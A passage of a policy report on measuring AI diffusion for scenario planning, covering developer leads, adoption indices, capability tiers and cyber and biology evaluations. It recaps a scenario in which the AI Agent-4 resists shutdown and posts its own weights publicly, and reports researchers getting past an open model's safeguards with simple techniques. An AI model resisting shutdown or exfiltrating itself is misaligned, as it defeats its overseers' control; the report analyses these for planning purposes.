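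Veld treats the size of the lead as an input, one of the scenario's two main "independent variables". Two US rivals trail OpenBrain by one month, DeepCent trails by more than six, and the dates stay close to those in *AI 2027*. The close race makes every company afraid to slow down. It also gives the US government an alternative to OpenBrain. When testers conclude that the company's best model, Agent-4, is probably pursuing goals of its own, the president can order its shutdown and let a rival's model continue. So with a smaller lead, companies face more pressure to take risks, but the US loses less by stopping any one of them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

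The story is not enough to settle that, because Veld changes other things too. Agent-4 resists shutdown instead of accepting it, making AI systems safe is slightly easier, and the US government is somewhat more competent. Any of these could explain why events turn out differently. Diffusion is also an outcome in the story. In November 2027 Agent-4 posts its own weights on public websites, and any government with enough compute can run it. The lead between companies, which Veld set at the start, then matters much less than who owns enough chips.

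Anthropic's two scenarios vary US policy and treat the US lead over China as the outcome. In one, the US tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the US does neither, and China is only a few months behind.

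A grid would have added a future where the US tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, and one where the US doesn't tighten them and keeps its lead. Without these, the two scenarios can illustrate Anthropic's view that policy decides the lead but cannot test it. Anthropic does address the objection that scarcity will force Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. It replies that their innovations have not made up for the shortage so far, and that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. Anthropic may well be right, but a planner would still want to see the future in which it is wrong, particularly since it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

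Anthropic's set distinguishes better between having a capability and using it. It treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts of the competition. In its second scenario, China's models are slightly weaker than America's, but China puts them to work faster and sells cheap, adequate systems to much of the world. OpenAI has also published four scenarios about the US and China. According to BestHub's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals about the US‑China AI Race*, two of the three factors OpenAI identifies as decisive are market shares across countries and domestic adoption, which both concern use. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, considered a factor for more than a billion weekly users but dropped it because it saw this as a consequence of other factors, such as capability and competition.

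Scenarios can also take companies' commercial interests as their input. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published scenarios in May 2026 for how AI markets could develop (CNAS, 2026). It expects commercial incentives to significantly affect how capabilities spread across those markets. On that view, a forecast of diffusion should start with what developers earn from keeping a model closed.

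In longer stories, diffusion is often both a cause and an effect. In "Decentralised Mayhem", another ending by Özcan and colleagues, a closed developer makes a breakthrough in 2027 and rivals hire away its researchers. Four months later an open-weight company publishes a model that is about as good. Outsiders remove its safeguards by December, a wave of automated hacking follows, and governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would be better to record openness separately for each date, because a single value could describe only the open world that caused the crisis or the closed one that governments tried to create afterwards.

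Diffusion is closer to a choice in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan rather than predicting it. According to the forum post *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), one thing people do with the extra decade is spread the technology's power widely. Someone has to decide how much diffusion is enough, so the useful measure would be progress towards that target.

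All of these scenario sets need an assumption about whether followers eventually catch up. A RAND report on how long early leads in AGI might last sets out two positions. One is that rivals can invest and imitate, so leads erode and the main uncertainty is how fast. The other is that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader stay ahead permanently. If the first is right, a scenario set can vary the lag between, say, three months and three years and cover most of what matters. If the second might be right, the set also needs a future in which the follower never catches up, which a lag measured in months can't represent.

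### One numeric story or a grid

The main advantage of numerical forecasts is that people can check them against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did this for the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, and the paper revised the lead among the top US companies to something more like zero to two months. It also estimated that progress on the predicted quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Nobody could have corrected the phrase "several US companies lead" this way, because it fits a lead of either one month or nine.

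The correction matters because a company with a nine-month lead could stop for half a year to investigate a worrying model and still be ahead, while a company with a one-month lead could not. This is presumably why Veld's variant, published a month before the grading, starts from a close race.

The revised figure is still less certain than it looks. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post pointed out that they never named the leading company, and that different companies now lead in different areas. If one company is ahead at coding and another at mathematics, each area has its own lag and there is no single lead. *AI 2027* obscures this problem by making the fictional OpenBrain the leader and using DeepCent to represent several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The grading also stopped at the end of 2025, so it did not cover the six-month Chinese lag that the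 scenario gives for mid-2026. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that US systems were "at least several months" ahead, which is consistent with six months but too vague to confirm it.

A single story also covers few possibilities. The AI Futures Project describes its scenario as one of many possible futures and considers it plausible that the progress shown during 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster. But the scenario sets DeepCent's lag in August 2027 at two months, without a range. Showing what would happen with a different lag takes another story. Veld wrote one of about 6,000 words, but it changed several assumptions at once.

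A grid makes such comparisons easy. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, and a user can change one factor while holding the other eight fixed, though this may not be possible once some combinations have been deleted and the rest merged. A grid doesn't show changes within a cell. If the lag fell from eleven months to one, every diffusion factor in the centre's grid would stay the same, although the fall would probably change what a safety regulator had time to do. An author could combine the two forms by using a grid to choose which futures to write, then giving each one a dated figure for the lag and stating which groups and capability tier it refers to.

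The Centre for Future Generations also revised its set, though without numbers. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, it added an ending to its fast-progress scenario in which development is spread across more developers and countries. The centre thought the US lead might narrow, but the lead factor would not change until the lead crossed the one-year line, so the centre had to make the change in the narrative.

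Where several sets agree, they do not count as independent estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland were in the expert group that commented on the centre's scenarios, and the centre used compute projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. Hobbs and Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD set, also contributed to the centre's work. If they are all wrong about how quickly rivals catch up, the mistake is likely to appear in more than one set.

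## Deciding whether to count those who can build AI or those who can use it

The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st for the share of people who use AI, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Singapore ranks second for use, although none of the leading developers comes from there. A scenario author therefore has to decide whether to count those who can build AI or those who can use it before choosing a threshold or a unit. Otherwise, "ten countries have it" could mean that ten countries can train a frontier model or that their citizens can open a chatbot, which are very different scenarios.

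### Four abilities

"Having AI" can mean at least four things. An actor may be able to train a frontier model, adapt an existing model and run it on hardware it controls, or use a model through someone else's service. It may also be able to absorb AI into an organisation by changing how the organisation works until its output changes.

| Ability | What it requires | Scenario question it answers |
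|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Large clusters of advanced chips, billions of dollars, data, specialist engineers | Who sets the pace of development, and who could slow it down? |
| Adapt and run an existing model | Published weights, some hardware, a few engineers | Who could carry on if a supplier cut them off, and who could remove a model's safeguards? |
| Use a model through a service | Electricity, an internet connection, basic digital skills, a supplier willing to sell at an affordable price | Who can benefit soon, and on whom do they depend? |
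| Absorb AI into an organisation | Capable managers, trained staff, usable data, money to reorganise, rules that permit it | Where will productivity and jobs change? |

An actor doesn't need to acquire these in order. A bank can reorganise its work around a rented model without access to the weights, and a country with a frontier laboratory may have many firms that use AI only to draft emails.

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for frontier development, infrastructure and use, which correspond roughly to the first three abilities. It has no index for absorption, which is the hardest of the four to observe from outside.

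### Who can build, and where the chips are

The resources for training AI are concentrated in very few places. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* lists compute, data, engineering talent, data centres and cutting-edge chips, and locates most of them in the United States and China. The gap between those two is also large. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites an estimate that four US companies made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. The largest US training run Luong lists for that year used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

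For other countries, a scenario author could look at where the chips are. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), examined nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

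Coding this as "24 countries can build frontier AI" would be a mistake. The researchers counted public cloud regions, so a region with a few suitable chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and the count omits clusters that developers and governments keep for themselves. A foreign company may also own the data centre, so Hawkins and colleagues ask which country the compute is in, which country's company owns the data centre, and which country's company supplies the chips.

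Whether to count data centres by location, owner or chip supplier depends on the event in the scenario. Location matters if a government wants to inspect a data centre, because the centre has to be on its own soil. Ownership matters if a foreign government orders its cloud companies to drop a customer, and the supplier matters if chip exports are limited. A country could have many data centres on its soil and still have no protection against losing cloud service or chip supplies.

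### Counting adaptations

Far more people can adapt a model than can train one. Luong reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, by March 2026. A derivative is a model made by modifying an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it on legal documents. No other family of models on the site had as many.

The figure is good evidence that adaptation doesn't require a frontier laboratory's resources. As a measure of how many actors have the ability, it is poor:

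- One person can upload dozens of derivatives, and some differ from the original only in being compressed to run on smaller machines.
- A company that adapts Qwen and keeps the result on its own servers adds nothing to the count. Neither does one that runs the model unchanged.
- Some of the people who build on Qwen could have managed without it. DeepSeek, for example, used Qwen for smaller versions of its R1 model.
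- The total includes derivatives of old and small models, so it doesn't show how many are anywhere near the frontier.

An author who uses such counts should at least include only models above the chosen capability tier and count uploaders instead of uploads. Even then, the count is a better measure of global diffusion than of diffusion in any one country, because a Hugging Face account doesn't reliably reveal where its owner is.

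### National measures of use

Microsoft provides the broadest comparison of use, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that creates text, images or other content) in a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustment is presumably largest in countries where people mainly use phones, since few phones run Microsoft's software.

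The latest edition, from September 2026, covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, up from 17.8% in the first. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The Chinese site ifeng (2026) reported rates of 33.0% for the United States, 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South.

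Much of the divide in AI use between North and South has little to do with who is allowed to use a model. In Microsoft's first-quarter report, 70.1% of people in the North had basic digital skills, against 48.2% in the South. If all AI users came from that group, then by our rough calculation about 39% of skilled people in the North would use AI and about 32% in the South. The North's rate would be 23% higher than the South's, compared with 79% higher among the whole working-age population. The percentages refer to slightly different age groups. Releasing more open-weight models would do little for people without an internet connection.

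Use can also rise when access rules stay the same. Use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% by mid-2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models getting better at local languages.

Anthropic's usage index is narrower and covers only its chatbot, Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude activity by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means average use. In 2025 Anthropic found values of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Income explains a good deal of the variation, and Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head tended to have 0.7% higher use. Australia now leads in the latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). It uses Claude more than six times as much as its population would predict, according to Tarre (2026) in *Australia tops Claude usage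 per capita, Anthropic says*.

Australia was only 11th in Microsoft's first-quarter ranking. Both results can be right, because Microsoft counts people who use any AI product, while Anthropic measures the volume of activity on its own. A small number of heavy users can raise Anthropic's figure a lot, and a country that prefers another company's chatbot will score low on it however much AI the country uses. Rankings also depend on whether use is divided by population. India's use per head was about a quarter of the world average in 2025, yet in January 2026 Anthropic listed it among the five countries with the highest total use. The figure per head suits an author interested in who shares the benefits, and the total suits one interested in where a service failure would disrupt the most work.

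### When use changes output

The best-known case for looking beyond invention is political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023). He argues that analysts misjudge a rising power if they study its capacity to innovate but neglect its diffusion capacity, meaning its ability to spread innovations through the economy. His historical cases are the United States in the Second Industrial Revolution, which was better at spreading technology than at inventing it, and the Soviet Union after the Second World War, where the reverse was true. Taking diffusion into account, he finds that China is far from being a science and technology superpower.

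China's government has since made absorption a priority. Luong describes an August 2025 plan that sets targets for integrating AI into industry, science and public services. The plan's success could matter more for the Chinese economy than whether China's best model is three or nine months behind. But Ding's argument is about long-run economic growth, so it is much less useful for a scenario in which one laboratory's model carries out a cyberattack in 2029.

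Measures of absorption are still weak. One possible measure is output in an industry that took up AI early. In the first quarter of 2026, developers worldwide uploaded code changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, 78% more often than a year before. In Japan the increase was 129%, even though Japan ranked 48th for the share of people using AI. That suggests one industry can change quickly in a country where most people don't use AI. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, and somebody would have to check what the code was for.

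The UK health department redefined access as the means to deploy AI at scale, which moves that axis towards absorption. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* had already included deployment infrastructure in its 2023 axis, so the change was smaller than it may seem. The new definition also suits a health service, because a hospital with incompatible record systems gains little when another company reaches the frontier. The King's Fund's *Implementation and scaling of AI in health and social care* notes that most AI tools in development for health care are not at the technical frontier, and warns that only the most digitally advanced providers may be able to use them.

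A drawback of the redefinition is that if two leading developers merged and doubled their prices, the department's measure might not change until hospitals began cancelling contracts. A health planner would therefore want to record the terms of supply separately.

### Singapore in two scenarios

Singapore shows how much a country's position can depend on whether we count those who can build AI or those who can use it. The table codes Singapore by each ability in two of the UK government's 2030 scenarios. The codings are illustrative and were made for this report, since neither scenario was written about Singapore.

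| Ability | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | No. Two US companies hold nearly all the market | No. A US partnership leads and China is catching up |
| Adapt and run a model | Yes, but open-weight models are about 18 months behind | Only older models, as notable developers have stopped publishing |
| Use the best systems through a service | Yes, they are on general sale | Yes, but only after the US government and its closest allies |
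| Absorb AI | Depends on Singapore's own firms and government | Depends on Singapore's own firms and government |

An author who counts builders would put Singapore at the bottom in both scenarios and see no reason for its government to plan differently for them. The scenarios differ when the author counts access to services instead. In Transformation Economy, Singapore can buy the same systems as the United States, and its high rate of use today suggests it would adopt them quickly. In Take-Off, access depends more on diplomatic ties than on the number of trained users, so Singapore has to wait behind the United Kingdom, a member of the Five Eyes alliance, even though a much larger share of Singaporeans than of Britons use AI now.

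Measuring absorption might give a different result again. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits countries such as Singapore with investing early in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. But in a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), only 24% of AI users in Singapore thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26%. Of the same group, 66% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, against 58% globally. These are workers' opinions and don't establish how much output has changed, but they suggest that Singapore's lead in absorption is smaller than its lead in use.

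### Keeping adoption out of the diffusion axis

Many scenario sets, including the UK government's, already have an axis for adoption. If the author also measures diffusion by how many people use AI, the set counts the same thing twice and the two axes necessarily move together. The set then leaves out two useful futures: one where people could use AI but don't, and one where they want to but can't. A government choosing between subsidised subscriptions and training courses needs both futures, because subscriptions help people who want to use AI but can't, while courses mainly help those who could but don't.

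The simplest solution is to use the diffusion axis for what people could do with AI and the adoption axis for what they actually do. Microsoft's user shares and Anthropic's index then belong entirely to adoption, and so does absorption. For access to services, the diffusion axis would record where suppliers sell a system, whom they refuse, and what it costs relative to local incomes. Derivative counts also record activity, so they can confirm that people can adapt a model but should not determine the diffusion score.

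Skills and infrastructure are harder to assign to an axis, as the health department's version shows. One way to decide is to imagine that everybody stopped using AI for a month but kept their accounts, equipment and training. The number of hospitals with the systems and staff to run an AI tool would stay the same, so it can go on the diffusion axis, while the number running one would fall to zero, so it measures adoption. Digital skills would also stay the same, so they can go on the diffusion axis, but an author who has already put them on the adoption axis as a cause of low use should leave them there.

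The axes will still be related, because people cannot adopt a system they cannot get. An author can rule out "no access, high adoption" as contradictory, as long as both values refer to the same capability tier. In Take-Off, for example, the public could be using last year's models every day for several months while only a government has the newest ones.

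## Setting the capability tier by general benchmarks or by dangerous capabilities

The number of developers counted as having advanced AI can fall from four to two when the test changes. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes results for five models on the same tests. All five scored at least 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights of these models private, and from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish theirs. But only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved at least 60% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

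If a scenario author sets the tier at 90% on the science questions, anyone can download the capability, but if the author sets it at 60% on the puzzles, two American companies control it. Both thresholds are illustrative, but any count of actors or lag is meaningless until the author fixes the tier.

### Relative and absolute tiers

A relative tier is a distance from the best model at the time, such as three months or five points on an index. An absolute tier is the ability to do a specific task, however good the best model is. In the invented example at the start of this report, the AI that could rewrite an old accounting program had reached an absolute tier.

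A model can drop out of a relative tier without changing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its developer published the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a tier included models no more than 90 days behind, to take an illustrative threshold, Kimi would have been in it in November and out of it in December. With an absolute tier set at Kimi's own score, the model would stay in, and the lag in reaching that tier would remain 64 days.

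Relative tiers suit questions about competition, such as whether a developer could pause without falling too far behind. Absolute tiers are better for questions about protection, because a bank that is vulnerable to a certain kind of attack does not become safer when other models surpass the attacker's.

Over a long horizon, a relative tier can also miss diffusion. It would show none if the number of developers within three months of the leader stayed at three until 2030, even if everyone else had acquired the abilities of 2026 by then. An absolute tier stops distinguishing scenarios once every model has passed it. A scenario set that looks several years ahead therefore probably needs both kinds, including at least one absolute tier that no model has reached yet.

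### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | Illustrative tier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computation spent on training | More than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | The same ability needs less compute every year |
| General index | Performance across many benchmarks | An ECI score of 170 | One number hides uneven abilities |
| Task length | How long an expert would need for the tasks a model can do | Eight-hour cyber tasks, half the time | The result depends heavily on the model's budget |
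| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | A loss of 0.76 on a fixed text | It leaves out later training |
| Dangerous capability | Whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specific harmful thing | Completing a simulated attack on a company network | Testers often keep the tests secret |

One advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), governments drafting AI laws largely assumed that more advanced capabilities would come from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Meanwhile, companies were finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

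A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater capability over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The Centre for Future Generations counted an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At Epoch's rate, a developer could match a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model two years later with about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the new model would not count as powerful under the centre's test.

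A general index such as the ECI avoids this drift. The method behind it, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or compute. CAISI builds a similar scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its usual form, a model of ability *θ* facing a task of difficulty *d* has

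odds of success = 10<sup>(*θ* − *d*)/400</sup>.

A model solves a task at its own level half the time, and a task 400 points easier about 91% of the time. The same scale can then cover models that were given different tests.

Index scores are estimates, so the tier definition needs to state how certain coders must be that a model qualifies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. If the tier were "better than Opus 5.5", coders might disagree about whether to include Astra. A score also gives little information about what a model can do. For example, Fable 5.2 set the ECI record in November with 174, but a hospital's security team can't tell from that number whether to worry about the model.

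Task length is easier to interpret. Researchers record how long human experts need for each task, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research applied this method to 291 cyber tasks. The best models could handle tasks that take experts about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about one doubling period behind, which implies that they could handle tasks about half as long.

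Those figures assume a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With ten million, the task length for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. By this report's calculation, that increase equals about ten months of progress at the study's rate, considerably more than the lag between open and closed models. A tier based on task length therefore needs to specify a token budget.

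### The exchange over perplexity

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss (lower is better) as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

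OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these measurements in November 2026 and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hoped the field could agree on common limits. Under the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

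Some research supports the idea. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike when they had the same pretraining loss. But those models were trained on the same data and divided text into tokens the same way, unlike models from rival companies.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss of OpenAI's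 models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A tier set by perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between.

The objection that companies' scores aren't comparable is more serious for measuring diffusion than for Pachocki's purpose. A company that wants to limit itself can compare its new model with its old ones on the same text. Someone measuring diffusion has to compare different companies, and OpenAI measured its figures on private code. Until developers agree on a common text and scoring method, perplexity can't show who has reached a tier.

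### Thresholds from safety frameworks

Some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for such a capability, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

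A dangerous-capability threshold depends on the user as well as the model. The same model might help a novice a great deal and add nothing for a specialist, so the tier has to specify the user. Developers also write their own frameworks, so two companies may use similar labels for different abilities. A coder should work from the description of the ability and record whether the developer demonstrated it or could not rule it out.

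### What the cyber tests found

Cyber is the dangerous capability with the best public evidence on diffusion. The most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026), put the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
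|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months (calculated here from release dates) |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, at levels from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of these tasks. The simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI estimates that one of them, with 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a model that was seven months older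 and was not at the frontier when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag was longer than AISI's headline range.

The longer lag on networks could mean that open-weight models are worse at hacking or at following any long plan, and AISI could not tell which. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The simulations also lacked active defenders, so success in one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

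The later figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack from a known weakness. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the longer lag does not prove that open-weight developers fell further behind over the summer. It is plausible that they did, though, because closed models made a large jump in April that GLM-5.2 had not matched. On one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

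CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether cyber ability spreads more slowly than general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber, which put it about six months behind in general and four on cyber. Epoch AI found a general lag of four months and a longer one on cyber. It also found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, a harmless skill. A scenario author therefore shouldn't assume that dangerous capabilities spread more slowly just because they are dangerous.

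An absolute tier can give a different answer from any of these scores. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. That was about five months after Anthropic, their employer, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Their conclusion is compatible with Epoch's 6 to 7 months, because two models can both pass a threshold although one of them scores lower. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other tests also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model:

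- In October the security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack simulations at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Epoch's researchers had it attack the Firefox browser in an isolated test environment. As Bogaart and colleagues report, it succeeded against six recent versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

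The results on the two browsers show how much the wording of an absolute tier matters. GLM-5.3 would meet a tier defined as "can attack a widely used browser" but not one defined as "can attack any widely used browser".

### Why biology is harder to code

Public evidence on biology is much thinner, particularly on how far open-weight models trail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first outperformed biologists with PhDs on a private set of open-ended questions in early 2024, and that by 2025 their scores were up to 60% higher than the experts'. In another study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol than a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These results would support an absolute tier for the best models, but they don't include a date on which an open-weight model reached the same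 level.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than US models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result is not evidence of greater ability.

GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos Preview on CAISI's general science questions, some of which concern biology, so textbook knowledge has probably spread widely. The result is only weak evidence about models' ability to give practical help in a laboratory. An author could use the cyber lag as a placeholder, although AISI explicitly warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities.

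### Adaptation buffers

The best argument for tiers based on dangerous capabilities is that they show how long people have to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argues that society is unlikely to stop the capability from spreading, so it should use this time to strengthen its defences.

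The buffer only makes sense for an absolute tier. A software company can prepare for models that build attacks from unreleased security fixes, for example by shipping the fixes faster. It can't prepare in any specific way for "models within five points of the frontier", because what those models can do keeps changing.

AISI's related term "preparation time" covers the period when defenders can use the most capable closed systems but the same abilities are not yet available without safeguards. It can be shorter than the adaptation buffer. If a developer keeps a new model to itself for two months, the buffer has already started, but outside defenders can't yet use the model to look for weaknesses.

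In a recent example, Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues put the buffer at about five months. But defenders also need time to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and the hospital group in the earlier example, which needs nine months to replace its software, would still have been exposed when GLM-5.3 arrived.

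### Objections to dangerous-capability tiers

These tiers are hard for an outside coder to check, because AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. But secrecy also makes the results more reliable in one respect, because developers can't train their models on the questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. *How far behind are open models?* also found longer lags on private benchmarks. As a reasonable compromise, the tester could publish the pass mark, the human comparison and the result, and let a second institute repeat the test in private.

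Safeguards are also easy to confuse with ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude. This difference affects who can misuse each model, but not which model is better at hacking. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the US models without the developers' external filters, then tested safeguards separately with the filters on. The separation was incomplete because the models' training could still make them refuse a task, and a refusal can look like a failure. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, AISI tried again.

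Calling a capability dangerous can hide its benefits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders.

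A scenario set shouldn't define its tiers in a way that settles whether wider diffusion is harmful. If the only tier is "can carry out a cyberattack", wider diffusion will look like a loss in every scenario. An author can avoid this by naming the tier after the underlying skill, such as finding flaws in software, and describing separately who uses it for attack and who uses it for defence.

### A template for a tier definition

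A tier definition should be detailed enough for two coders to classify the same model the same way. The values on the right are illustrative and follow the format of AISI's network simulations.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Relative or absolute | Absolute |
| Ability | The task, and the user if a person is involved | Complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours |
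| Test | Who runs it and what they publish | A government institute publishes results but not the tasks |
| Pass mark | Success rate and number of attempts | At least 3 of 10 runs |
| Budget | Tokens or money, and tools | 100 million tokens per run, standard security tools |
| Human help | What people may do during the test | None |
| Safeguards | Whether they are on or off | Off where possible; testers repeat refused tasks and record the refusals |
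| Systems | Whether unreleased models count | Yes, if the institute has tested them |
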